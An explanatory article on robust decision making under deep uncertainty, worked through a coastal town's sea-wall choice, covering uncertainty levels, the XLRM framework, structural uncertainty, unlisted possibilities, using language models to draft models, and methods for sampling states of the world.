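# Robust decision making under deep uncertainty

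## What deep uncertainty is and how the method responds to it

Robust decision making is a family of methods for choosing a policy when the people concerned cannot agree on how likely different futures are, or on the model that connects their actions to results. Analysts simulate each policy on a computer under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them, and identify the conditions in which each policy fails. Planners have used the approach for water supply, flood protection, energy and defence.

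A typical case is a coastal town deciding how high to build a sea wall that will stand for most of a century. How far the sea rises in that time depends on future greenhouse gas emissions and on how ice sheets respond to warming, where scientific models differ. The town could build for a central forecast, say 0.6 metres by 2100, but it will have spent too much if the sea rises by only 0.3 metres, and it will flood despite the wall if the sea rises by a full metre. Even the best available forecast is a poor guide here because so much depends on what happens if it is wrong, which a single number does not show.

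Forecasts for large infrastructure projects can go wrong. Most studies for the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and changes in ferry prices. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than planners had predicted.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists have long sorted decisions by how much the decider knows. The economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty in 1921, and Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the best-known version of the division in 1957. *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of robust decision making (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), describes three categories. Under certainty, each action always leads to one specific outcome. Under risk, each action leads to one of several outcomes, and the decider knows the probability of each. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are "completely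 unknown, or not even meaningful". A bet on a fair roulette wheel is a decision under risk, unlike the town's decision about its wall.

*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) divides Luce and Raiffa's broad category of uncertainty more finely. Its scale starts from determinism, an unattainable ideal in which we know everything precisely. Next comes statistical uncertainty, which statistics can describe adequately, such as the measurement error of a tide gauge. Under scenario uncertainty, analysts can give a range of possible outcomes but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to put a probability on any of them. Under recognised ignorance, they know neither the relationships at work nor the statistics, and have only a weak basis for writing scenarios. The scale ends in total ignorance, where we are not even aware that we lack knowledge.

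Different parts of one problem can have different levels of uncertainty. The town's engineers might have excellent statistics on storm surges but three incompatible models of an ice sheet. Walker and colleagues warn that anyone who considers only the statistical part tacitly assumes that the model describes the real system reasonably well. They also point out that research can increase uncertainty by revealing unsuspected complications. This weakens the case for waiting for better science before building.

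Deep uncertainty is usually defined as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that describe the forces shaping the future, the probability distributions for the key variables, or how to value the outcomes. This definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), the founding book of the method, which came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A later RAND brief, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), leaves out how to value the outcomes and defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the model or the probabilities that a decision depends on.

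The shorter version is probably more useful. People disagree about how much a flooded house should count against a rise in taxes, but analysts can deal with that by reporting several measures of performance side by side. Reporting more measures does not resolve the uncertainty about future sea levels.

Both definitions include disagreement as well as ignorance, so a council faces deep uncertainty if one member is sure of a 0.3-metre rise and another is sure of a full metre. Sometimes the evidence supports a range of probabilities, say between 10 and 30 percent, but no single figure. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest giving this case its own level, between statistical and scenario uncertainty.

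### The table of results

A policy, written $l$ (for "lever"), is one of the options that analysts compare. It may be a fixed action, such as building a two-metre wall, or a rule for acting as events unfold, such as raising the wall once the sea has risen by 0.3 metres. A state of the world, written $s$ and also called a future, is one complete set of values for the model's uncertain inputs. If experts disagree about which model to use, the state also includes the choice of model. The ensemble is the set of states in which analysts test every policy.

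The simulation model takes one policy and one state and returns a number, $f(l,s)$, for the policy's performance in that state, such as its cost or the amount of water it delivers. Running the model for every policy in every state fills a table with one row for each policy and one column for each state.

Suppose the town considers three policies in just three states, and let $f(l,s)$ be the total cost over the century, construction plus flood damage, in millions of euros:

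| Policy | Sea rises 0.3 m | Sea rises 0.6 m | Sea rises 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present wall | 10 | 60 | 200 |
| Raise it a little | 40 | 50 | 130 |
| Raise it a lot | 100 | 100 | 105 |

Each policy is the cheapest in one column. Conventional decision analysis breaks the deadlock by giving each state a probability $p(s)$, multiplying each entry by the probability of its column, and adding along the row:

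$$E(l) = \sum_{s} p(s)\, f(l,s)$$

The policy with the lowest expected cost wins. (A fuller analysis would first convert the costs into utilities, to allow for the possibility that a loss of 200 million hurts more than twice as much as a loss of 100 million.) Here is what three sets of weights do to the town's choice:

| Weights on 0.3 m, 0.6 m and 1.0 m | Keep | Raise a little | Raise a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
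| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | **44** | 52 | 100.5 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 92 | **72** | 101.5 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 153 | 105 | **103.5** |

So the weights decide the matter, and whoever supplies them has in effect chosen the wall.

Lempert and colleagues accepted that where its assumptions hold, formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a decision. But in Scientific American the same three researchers wrote that under deep uncertainty "the machinery of prediction and decision making seizes up". They argued that nobody knows the probabilities the analysis needs for the long-term future. A technological breakthrough or a political revolution could outweigh everything else, and there is no record of frequencies from which to estimate the chance of either. They thought experts could not supply the missing probabilities, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to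 be surprised.

Lempert and colleagues also made a political argument. The many parties to a climate policy decision know that certain assumptions favour certain policies, so each will pick the probabilities that suit the position it already holds. Lempert and colleagues thought scientists might agree on some physical quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, but saw no prospect of agreement on the future cost of clean technology. This argument seems weaker than the first. Parties who would argue over probabilities can also argue over which states of the world to include, and critics doubt that the method avoids probabilities.

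Analysts can still use a table without weights. They can compare the worst entry in each row, for instance, or how far each policy falls short of the best one in each column. They can also ask what somebody would have to believe about the future to prefer one policy to another. Lempert and colleagues call this running the analysis backward, in contrast to the usual "predict-then-act" order.

For example, if everyone accepts a weight of 0.3 for the middle state in the town's table, keeping the present wall is cheapest on average as long as the weight on a one-metre rise is below 0.18. The small raise is cheapest from there to about 0.67, and the large raise is cheapest above that. Two councillors who put the chance of a one-metre rise at 5 and 15 percent can stop arguing, since both figures favour keeping the present wall. If their figures are 10 and 30 percent, they favour different policies,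 and they need to settle only whether the chance is above or below 18 percent.

The 2013 brief reports a real case of this kind. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which promised insurers compensation for losses from very large attacks if they offered cover against attacks of all sizes. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury both estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

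RAND's analysts ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs. Two of these best separated the cases in which the Act saved public money from those in which it did not: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of September 11, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would cover. The Act saved money over a wide range of both, and assuming almost any compensation above zero would have reversed the two agencies' answer. Congress renewed the Act. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis played a significant part in the debate, though this is RAND's own account of its influence.

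### Where the method came from

Robustness as a test for plans is older than the computing power that RDM relies on. Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, studied firms that invest in stages over many years, so the scheme that looks best today may prove a poor one before it is finished. Jonathan Rosenhead, an operational researcher at the London School of Economics, developed a simple measure for such cases. The robustness of a first step is the share of acceptable end points at the planning horizon that the step leaves within reach. If five final designs for a sea defence would be acceptable, and pouring narrow foundations now rules out three, the foundations score 2/5. Buying a wide strip of land behind the shore might score 4/5.

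Rosenhead counted the options that a decision kept open, whereas the RAND researchers later compared performance across futures. But they drew on his work for the claim that people making long-term decisions do not look for the optimum.

Steven Bankes, also at RAND, contributed the computing side. His *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguished two uses of a model that people often confuse. In the familiar use, modellers consolidate what they know into a single model and use it to predict how the real system will behave. That works for an aircraft wing, where engineers can check the predictions against tests. In exploratory modelling, the analyst admits that many of the model's details are guesses and treats each run as an experiment that shows what would follow if those guesses were right. One run is of little use, but a few thousand with different guesses can reveal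 that a policy fails whenever two particular conditions coincide, even if no single run is an accurate forecast.

Lempert and colleagues combined these ideas in 2003, using global sustainable development over the twenty-first century as their test problem. They proposed using ensembles of hundreds to millions of cases, and preferring strategies that perform reasonably well against the alternatives in a wide range of futures over strategies that are optimal in one. They expected most of the robust strategies to adapt as information arrives. The field gained a professional society in December 2015.

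### RDM and its neighbours

Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), from which the society takes its name, is a family of methods. Robust Decision Making (RDM), when capitalized, is the specific procedure developed at RAND. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still presents RDM as one method within DMDU.

Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU*, describe several of the others. Many-objective RDM extends the RAND procedure. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a largely Dutch development, lays out a plan as a sequence of actions, with signals for when to move from one to the next. Info-gap decision theory starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before a policy misses its target. These methods overlap. Kwakkel and Haasnoot cite two studies in which info-gap and RDM reached fairly similar, though not identical, results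 on the same problem, and another that recommends combining RDM with pathways, since RDM supplies a process for designing adaptive plans and pathways supply a structure for them.

Outsiders are more likely to confuse RDM with scenario planning, the practice of writing a few contrasting stories about the future and discussing how an organisation would fare in each. People remember stories, and managers who would reject a single unwelcome forecast will often consider it as one of a set. Lempert and colleagues valued these advantages but objected that any choice of three or four stories is arbitrary and that the technique includes no systematic way to compare policies. They also cite psychological research which found that people favour plots that turn on one dramatic event over plots in which small changes accumulate, a bias that is unhelpful when planning for a gradual rise in sea level.

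Scenario planning covers very few of the possible futures. The terrorism insurance study had seventeen uncertain inputs, and even three possible values for each would give more than 129 million combinations, of which three stories would cover only three. A few thousand simulations also cover only a tiny fraction, but analysts can spread them across the whole range and search the results for patterns. RDM also produces a handful of scenarios, which are short descriptions of the futures in which a policy fails. Analysts draw these from the simulation results, whereas scenario planners write theirs at the start.

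None of this amounts to a formula that picks the winner. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that RDM consists mainly of procedures for framing and exploring a decision, and they quote its developers' own statement that it "does not determine the best strategy". The developers do have a view of what a good strategy looks like, namely one that is satisfactory in a wide range of futures, but they leave the final trade-offs to the people responsible. The work usually goes round more than once, in these steps:

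1. Set up the problem: agree on the policies, the uncertain inputs, the model and the measures of performance.
2. Sample states of the world to form the ensemble.
3. Simulate every policy in every state, which fills the table of $f(l,s)$.
4. Score each policy by summarising its row of the table.
5. Find failures: search for simple conditions that separate the states in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds.
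6. Revise the policies to cope with those conditions, and test them again.
7. Choose among the policies that remain, with their trade-offs in view.

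## Setting up the problem

Before running a model, the people involved have to agree on what goes into it. RDM analysts record this in a four-part table called XLRM, which Lempert and colleagues set out in their 2003 book. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the factors that affect the outcome but lie outside the decision maker's control. L stands for policy levers, the actions the decision maker can take. R stands for the relationships, normally a simulation model, that turn a choice of levers and a set of uncertain values into results. M stands for the measures people will use to judge those results. In the notation of the previous section, L supplies the policies $l$, X supplies the states $s$, R is the function $f$, and M determines what kind of number $f(l,s)$ is.

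### The coastal town

The town's first table varied only the rise in the sea. A fuller version of its problem, which replaces that one, has four uncertainties:

| Part | The town's entry |
|---|---|
| X, uncertainties | How far the sea rises; how high storms lift the water above it; what a wall costs to build; the discount rate |
| L, levers | A: no new defences; B: a high sea wall; C: a moderate wall |
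| R, relationships | A model of flooding, damage and cost |
| M, measure | Net benefit over the century, in millions of euros |

For each year, the model adds the storm height to the sea level and compares the total with the top of the defences. If the water is higher, the town floods, and deeper water does more damage. Net benefit is the value of the seafront to the town, less flood damage and the cost of building:

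$$f(l,s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{V - D_t(l,s)}{(1+r)^t} - K(l,s)$$

Here $V$ is the seafront's value per year, $D_t$ is the flood damage in year $t$, $T$ is the number of years, and $K$ is the building cost, which the town pays at the start (zero under A). The discount rate $r$ is the percentage by which the town marks down gains and losses for each year of delay. It matters greatly here because the wall would prevent most of its damage late in the century. Avoiding €100 million of damage fifty years from now is worth about €61 million today at 1 percent, and less than €9 million at 5 percent.

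The discount rate is an odd entry under X. Two councillors may favour different rates because they disagree about how much today's taxpayers owe to people not yet born, and measurement can't settle that question. The rate can still go under X, since running the model at several rates shows whether the disagreement changes the choice of wall.

$V$ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy does best in a given state. It is included so that bad futures get low values. If the town measured B and C only by their gain over A, A would get zero in every state, including those where half the town is lost to the sea.

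### Who fills in the table

In RDM the stakeholders, those who make the decision or have to live with it, help fill in all four parts, as Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) note in a review of the method's first step. In the town, the council knows which walls it could afford, residents know what they want to protect, climate scientists and engineers know about seas and storms, and modellers write the equations. The entries change as people see early results and object to them, which Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, calls "deliberation with analysis".

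Whether a factor is a lever or an outside uncertainty depends on who is deciding. In the lake problem, a standard test case that Pei and colleagues use, a community earns money from activities that pollute a lake, and too much pollution ruins the lake permanently. The community's emissions are a lever for the community but an outside uncertainty for a regulator who can only remove pollution afterwards. Likewise, global emissions belong under X for the town and partly under L for a large country.

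Analysts who fill in the table on their own can easily get a neat answer to the wrong problem. The two agencies that estimated the cost of terrorism insurance for Congress made a similar mistake when they left out later compensation. Engineers might list three wall heights and never consider moving the lowest street uphill.

If the analysts list too few states under X, they may also eliminate a good policy before the council sees it. Suppose they include no sea-level rise above half a metre, and the moderate wall holds back every storm in that range. Then B costs more than C and protects no better in any listed state, so the analysts eliminate B. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, warn of this error and of the opposite one, in which listing too many states leaves in options that should be eliminated.

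Net benefit adds up euros regardless of whose they are, so flooding a street of cheap houses counts for less than flooding one expensive hotel. Residents of that street would probably want a second measure, such as the number of homes flooded. A real study would report both, but one is enough to follow the arithmetic.

### Predicting and exploring

The town cannot check its flood model against the year 2100, so it can use the model only for what Bankes called exploratory modelling. Each run shows only what the net benefit of C would be if a particular set of assumptions about sea-level rise, storm height, the cost of the wall and the discount rate were true.

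With three possible values for each of its four uncertainties, the town has 81 states. Only one has all four values in the middle, so there is little reason to treat that run as the forecast and the rest as a check on it. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, calculate how quickly the problem grows as inputs are added. With 15 independent, normally distributed inputs, there is about an even chance that at least one will be more than two standard deviations from its mean. With 250 inputs, the same is true for three standard deviations. Real inputs are often correlated, which weakens the effect, but an uncertain factor left out of the model can still affect the outcome. At the turn of the century, energy planning models projected almost no solar power, which is now central to planning.

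Elder and colleagues describe three ways to read a model result. Suppose onshore wind capacity in a model is 20 to 50 percent higher when a policy offsets investors' risk. The predictive reading is that such a policy would raise actual wind capacity by that much, and the prescriptive reading is that governments should adopt it. The diagnostic reading is that offsetting risk lowers interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to finance. Elder and colleagues consider only the diagnostic reading justified, because people who know about lending can test it without using the model.

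RDM compares policies by their numerical results, so the town's model still has to be roughly right about the difference between B and C, even if it is badly wrong about the state of the town in 2100. Elder and colleagues admit they know of no study, including their own, that follows all of their advice on exploring uncertainty and testing and communicating explanations.

Simpler models suit robust decision making (RDM). If a detailed flood model takes an hour per run, testing three policies in a thousand states of the world takes 125 days on one computer. A crude model that runs in a second takes 50 minutes, so analysts have time to change the inputs and run the test again.

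### When the equations are in doubt

The town's four uncertainties are all numbers that go into one model, but the model's equations may also be wrong, which is called structural uncertainty. Suppose one group of engineers thinks that if water spills over the wall, the wall will hold and the damage will be €10 million, while another thinks the wall will give way and the damage will be €200 million. The analysts can build both versions of the model and add the choice of version as a fifth entry under X, which doubles the number of states from 81 to 162.

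The average of the two is €105 million, a flood that neither group expects. A council that saw only the average would not learn that its choice of wall might depend on whether walls collapse. Climate scientists often average the forecasts of rival models, which saves effort, but keeping the models separate fits what Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, calls "model pluralism" and counts among the central features of DMDU. This is still fairly unusual in energy planning, where, according to Elder and colleagues, most studies that explore uncertainty vary only the input data.

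Running several models doesn't guarantee that one of them is right. Both of the town's flood models might leave out insurers, who could refuse cover after the first bad flood, so that families leave and there is less to protect. The models would then agree and both be wrong. Earlier work, partly Manski's own, compared climate policies across six prominent climate models, and Dominitz and Manski point out that nothing shows any of the six is correct.

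Dominitz and Manski also give a historical case. The economists Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent tried to explain why the US Federal Reserve was slow to bring down inflation in the 1970s by representing it as weighing three models of the economy from 1960 onwards. Two of the models came out of research that nobody had yet done in 1959, so Cogley and Sargent gave each of them a starting probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski think it would be more accurate to say that in 1959 these two models were not on anybody's list of possible models.

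A different approach starts from one model and considers every alternative within a set distance of it, as Sargent and Lars Hansen did for monetary policy. This covers countless small errors in the equations, but a process that the model lacks altogether, like the insurers' retreat, could lie well outside that distance. Elder and colleagues think some of the most influential uncertainties may not fit into a model at all, and they worry that several hundred scenarios can look exhaustive when they aren't. They suggest discussing such factors in words, or at least acknowledging them.

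### Possibilities that nobody listed

Philosophers call this problem unawareness. Mogensen and Thorstad define it as failing to consider or conceive of some state, act or outcome relevant to the decision. The town might overlook a state (insurers leaving), an act (moving the lowest street) or an outcome (a wall trapping rainwater behind it).

Mogensen and Thorstad think RDM reduces unawareness by simulating a wide range of possibilities and by encouraging participants to invent new strategies and rerun the analysis. Lempert and colleagues already expected in 2003 that users would keep adding futures and strategies as they went, reasoning that nobody can know at the start which factors will prove relevant.

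This seems right, but the two mechanisms help in different ways. Simulation can expose a bad outcome from a combination that nobody had thought about, as long as every ingredient is already in the table. Running the flood model a thousand more times will never add the insurers to the table. Somebody has to think of them, which is a practical reason to invite people who see the town differently. A finished table also doesn't show how much is missing, and Mogensen and Thorstad accept that some unawareness will always remain.

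They mention the argument that robust policies still help because a policy that does acceptably in all the known futures may be more likely to avoid catastrophe in the unknown ones, but they are not sure they endorse it. The argument is plausible if the surprise is a worse version of a known future, such as a bigger storm, and much less plausible if it is different in kind.

In November 2026, the economists Dominitz and Manski proposed including the missing possibilities in the mathematics. Standard decision theory treats each state as either possible or impossible, which amounts to giving it a number $\mu(s)$ of 1 or 0. Dominitz and Manski allow any value in between and call it the state's degree of membership, a term from fuzzy set theory. They also add a residual state for "none of the above", written $r$ in their paper and $\rho$ here to distinguish it from the discount rate. The town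 could then give a two-metre rise a membership of 0.3, instead of having to include or exclude it when choosing ranges.

Unlike probabilities, memberships need not add up to one. The council can raise the membership of a two-metre rise from 0.3 to 0.6 without changing the others, but raising its probability would mean lowering at least one other probability. Assigning probabilities also assumes that the list includes the true outcome.

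The difference can disappear in practice. One of their rules multiplies each result by the state's membership and adds up the products. For a finite list of states, this rule picks the same policy as an ordinary expected-value calculation that uses the memberships divided by their total as probabilities. The sum also depends on how finely the analysts divide the futures. Adding the second flood model doubles the number of listed states and roughly doubles their combined weight, while the residual state's weight stays the same.

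Their other rule suits a large ensemble better. It uses regret, the gap between a policy's result in a state and the best result that any compared policy achieves there:

$$\min_{l}\ \max_{s}\ \mu(s)\,\bigl[\max_{k} f(k,s) - f(l,s)\bigr]$$

The council multiplies each regret by the state's membership, finds the largest product for each policy, and picks the policy whose largest product is smallest. Duplicate states make no difference to a maximum. (Dominitz and Manski reject the equivalent rule for worst results. If every result is positive, an impossible state with membership zero gives every policy a weighted result of zero, and all the policies tie.)

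Nobody knows what a policy would achieve in the residual state, so Dominitz and Manski ask only for bounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the council compares only B and C, and that the largest weighted regret across the listed states is 25 for C and 40 for B. The rule then picks C. If the council also judges that B would do better than C by 40 to 100 million in any unlisted future, C's weighted regret in the residual state is up to $100\,\mu(\rho)$ and B's is zero. The choice then switches to B once $\mu(\rho)$ exceeds 0.4.

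Dominitz and Manski read the precautionary principle as a preference for options less exposed to unpleasant surprises. They argue that if warming may exceed every model's forecast, earlier studies were too optimistic and rapid emission cuts may be the safe option.

This argument depends mostly on the bounds. The council had to know that surprises favour the high wall, but the high wall is the bigger waste if the insurers leave and the town empties. Suppose a surprise could favour either wall by up to 100 million. Then C still wins while $\mu(\rho)$ is below 0.4, and from 0.4 upwards the two walls tie, so the residual state gives no reason to prefer B. Dominitz and Manski concede that people may find it hard to put a number on $\mu(\rho)$. They think the main open question is whether the idea is useful in practice, and they plan to try it on real decision makers.

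### Drafting the model with AI

Residents describe floods in ordinary words, and turning those words into variables and equations takes time. Pei and colleagues tried using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, an OpenAI language model, to write the first draft. The researchers first paste in a plain description of the problem and ask for its components, including the deep uncertainties. They then ask for a version from each interested party's point of view, and have the AI combine these into one model and write it as a Python program that standard DMDU software can run. At every step they check the answer and ask for corrections.

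They tested this on the lake problem and on a wind-power company bidding in an electricity market. The market problem came in two forms, a full description and a brief one closer to what a non-specialist might write. Over four runs of each, they needed this many rounds of correction on average:

| Step | Lake | Market, full description | Market, brief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the components | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
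| Separate the points of view | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Combine them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write the program | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The brief description left out the eight deep uncertainties, and the AI at first identified none of them. After corrections, it identified every component in every run. The programs also needed testing. In one run, the lake program searched for the pollution threshold in the wrong range and generated the natural inflow of pollution incorrectly. Once corrected, the lake programs matched the standard version apart from random variation.

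Those results show that the AI can reproduce a model the researchers already had in mind, but not that it can help people notice what they have missed, which Pei and colleagues also hope for. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves and counted an answer as correct when it agreed with them. In the brief market case, the AI suggested that some supposedly constant quantities might shift over the long term, and the researchers had it remove the suggestion. They also chose the two points of view in advance and decided against a slower version of ChatGPT because it kept adding components they had not specified. Some of those additions might have been useful in a real planning exercise.

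*BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, May 2026), a broader benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It tested seven language models from Google and Anthropic on building and discussing simulation models. In one set of tests, the language models had to turn simple sentences into maps of causes and effects. The sentences used invented nouns so that the language models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each passed between 83 and 100 percent of these tests. Three other tests covered real-world subjects, for which experts had decided which causal links a good map must include. None of the language models passed more than one of the three. Three tests is a very small sample, and the scores are probably out of date because stronger models have since come out.

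In the same benchmark, the seven AI systems were much better at explaining errors than at fixing them. Given models with known mistakes, they passed 71 to 100 percent of the tests when they had to describe the mistakes, and at most 43 percent when they had to fix them. Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest giving the explanations back to the AI as instructions for the repair.

Asking an AI to speak for absent people carries a further risk. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025), a review of how AI is used to simulate individual behaviour, warns that language models may under-represent minority perspectives and miss power imbalances. It advises modellers to check the output with stakeholders. Metcalf and Schoenberg's benchmark does not yet test for this kind of bias.

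## Sampling the states of the world

The town's four inputs, with three values each, gave 81 states of the world. Most RDM studies instead draw values from continuous ranges, so one state might combine a sea-level rise of 0.47 metres with a discount rate of 2.3 percent. Analysts first have to decide which inputs to vary, over what ranges, which values should come up more often, whether some inputs move together, and how many states to draw. Each of these decisions can change which wall looks best.

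### Inputs, ranges and prior distributions

If analysts leave an uncertain input out of the sample, every run uses the same value for it. A town that fixes the discount rate at 3 percent will never see that the case for a high wall depends on the rate. But each extra input spreads the same number of runs over a larger space. Elder and colleagues point out that merging inputs leaves room for more exploration. The town could, for example, use one input for the cost of a wall instead of separate prices for concrete, steel and labour, though this would not reduce the underlying uncertainty about those prices.

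To see how the range affects the choice, suppose that only sea-level rise varies. The high wall (B) costs €30 million more than the moderate wall (C) and holds in every state. C holds up to a rise of 0.7 metres, and beyond that the town suffers flood damage with a present value of €100 million. B is therefore better on average if C fails in more than 30 percent of the states.

| Prior distribution of sea-level rise | Share of states in which C floods | Better on average |
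|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.2 to 0.8 m | 16.7% | C, by €13.3 million |
| Uniform, 0.2 to 1.0 m | 37.5% | B, by €7.5 million |
| Triangular, 0.2 to 1.0 m, peak at 0.5 m | 22.5% | C, by €7.5 million |

A uniform distribution makes every value in the range equally likely. The triangular distribution's density rises linearly from zero at 0.2 metres to a peak at 0.5, then falls linearly to zero at 1.0, so the probability of a value above 0.7 metres is $(1.0-0.7)^2/[(1.0-0.2)(1.0-0.5)] = 0.225$. The walls and their costs are the same in all three rows.

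*Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar result from an earlier airport planning experiment. A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the sampled futures covered a narrow range of demand for flights, but the adaptive plan did better when the range was wide.

Physics sometimes limits the range of values to sample. In *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, a study of flood defences on the Po River in Italy, Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022) were uncertain how high the water must be for a levee to fail. They varied the level from the top of the levee down to about two metres below it, since they estimated that lower water could not cause a breach. Sea-level rise has no such obvious limit, and planners who rely on published projections may sample too narrow a range. Shortridge (2016), in *Robust Water Resources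 Management Under Climatic and Environmental Uncertainty*, gives the example of flood protection in Ho Chi Minh City, which was designed using climate projections available in 1999. Newer projections already suggest that it will be insufficient.

RDM analysts usually draw deeply uncertain inputs from uniform distributions. They reason that if the range is wide enough and they treat every part of it equally, the way they generate the states shouldn't affect the result. Ciullo and colleagues call this reasoning "scenario neutrality".

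A uniform distribution can throw away evidence, though. Take climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reports that the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C and a 66 percent chance that the true value lies between 2.5 and 4°C. Analysts who drew uniformly from 1.5 to 6°C would put only a third of their states in that interval. If everyone involved in the decision accepts the assessment, there seems to be little reason to leave it out of the sampling.

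Informed distributions can also overstate what is known, for example when analysts treat the spread of many climate models' forecasts as a probability distribution. Shortridge argues that this spread mostly measures how far the models agree. Many of the models share parts of their structure, so the spread probably understates the uncertainty. In Ethiopia, where Shortridge studied reservoirs, some climate models project more rain and others less.

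Even a uniform distribution requires a choice of scale. Suppose the town lets the discount rate vary from 1 to 5 percent. If the analysts draw the rate uniformly, half of the draws will be below 3 percent. They could instead draw uniformly from the present value of €100 million in fifty years, which runs from about €9 million to €61 million over the same range of rates. Half of the draws will then correspond to a rate below about 2.1 percent, and lower rates favour the high wall. Neither choice is more neutral than the other, and critics of the method take this to show that any ensemble contains a judgement of probability.

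### Inputs that move together

The simplest procedure draws each input separately, which assumes that the inputs are independent. Suppose the town is in trouble only when both the sea-level rise and the storm height are in the top tenth of their ranges. If the two are independent, this happens in 1 percent of states. If they always reached their top tenths together, it would happen in 10 percent, even though the range and distribution of each input would be the same.

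When analysts have data on how uncertain factors vary together, they can build that relationship into the sample. Ciullo and colleagues expected floods on the Po to coincide to some extent with floods on two of its tributaries, the Secchia and the Panaro. They fitted a Gaussian copula, a formula that links several random quantities without changing the distribution of each one, to 29 years of simulated daily flows. For every flood on the Po, they then drew tributary floods of the kind that tend to accompany it.

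The future strength of the correlation may be uncertain, in which case the town could sample it as another input.

### Drawing the states

Plain Monte Carlo sampling imitates a series of independent lottery draws:

1. Generate a random number between 0 and 1 for each input.
2. Turn each number into a value. For a uniform range, go that fraction of the way along it, so that 0.61 in the range from 0.2 to 1.0 metres gives $0.2 + 0.61 \times 0.8 = 0.688$ metres. For any other prior distribution, take the value that has 61 percent of the probability below it.
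3. Combine the values into one state of the world, and start again with fresh random numbers until there are enough states.

Chance can leave large gaps in a small sample of this kind. Latin hypercube sampling prevents gaps along each input. To draw $n$ states:

1. Cut each input's range into $n$ strips of equal probability (for a uniform distribution, strips of equal width).
2. Draw one value at random inside each strip.
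3. Shuffle the list of values for each input separately.
4. Combine the first value on every list into the first state, the second values into the second state, and so on.

Here are four draws by each method for two of the town's inputs. M marks the plain Monte Carlo draws and L the Latin hypercube draws:

| Storm height | Rise 0.2–0.4 m | Rise 0.4–0.6 m | Rise 0.6–0.8 m | Rise 0.8–1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
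| 2.5–3.0 m | M | L | M | |
| 2.0–2.5 m | L | | | |
| 1.5–2.0 m | M | | M | L |
| 1.0–1.5 m | | | L | |

The plain draws miss two of the four columns, including the one for sea-level rises above 0.8 metres. The Latin hypercube has exactly one draw in each row and each column, so its average sea-level rise must lie between 0.5 and 0.7 metres, close to the true mean of 0.6. Four plain draws could average anything from 0.2 to 1.0 metres.

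However, neither method has a draw in the top right corner, which combines a high storm with a high sea and should worry the town most. Shuffling also removes any correlation between inputs, so analysts who want one have to pair the values to produce it. Ciullo and colleagues used a Sobol sequence, a list of points that follows a mathematical rule designed to fill the whole space evenly, including combinations of inputs.

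### How many draws

For independent draws, the typical error in a policy's average result is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the policy's results across states and $n$ is the number of draws. If $\sigma$ is €50 million, 100 draws give an error of about €5 million and 10,000 draws an error of €0.5 million. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

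To choose between two walls, the town needs the difference between their averages. This is a good reason to test every policy in the same states, because a run of unlucky draws then affects all of them. In the example with the uniform range up to 1.0 metres, B is better by €7.5 million on average, and the difference between the walls has a standard deviation of about €48 million. With 100 draws, the standard error of that average is €4.8 million, and about one sample in twenty will favour C by accident. With 1,000 draws this almost never happens. Extra draws reduce the error due to chance but don't correct a badly chosen range. If the range stops at 0.8 metres, 1,000 draws will favour C almost every time.

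Rare combinations need more draws than averages do. If a region holds a share $p$ of the probability, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent draws falls in it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The corner where sea-level rise and storm are both in their top tenth holds 1 percent of the probability if the two are independent. The chance of hitting it at least once is 63 percent in 100 draws and 95 percent in 300. Latin hypercube sampling raises the 63 percent only to 67. It helps much more when the region depends on one input, since a hundred Latin hypercube draws always include exactly one from the top 1 percent of sea-level rises. A single hit also does little to show where the dangerous region begins, and even a thousand draws would put only about ten states in the corner.

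Unlike the average, the worst result in a sample can only stay the same or get worse as draws are added. If the rise is drawn uniformly from 0.2 to 1.0 metres, the highest value in the sample averages 0.93 metres with ten draws and 0.99 with a hundred. With more draws it approaches 1.0 metres, the upper limit the analysts chose, and it would approach 2.0 if they had set the limit there. A policy's worst case in a large sample therefore depends largely on the analysts' choice of limit.

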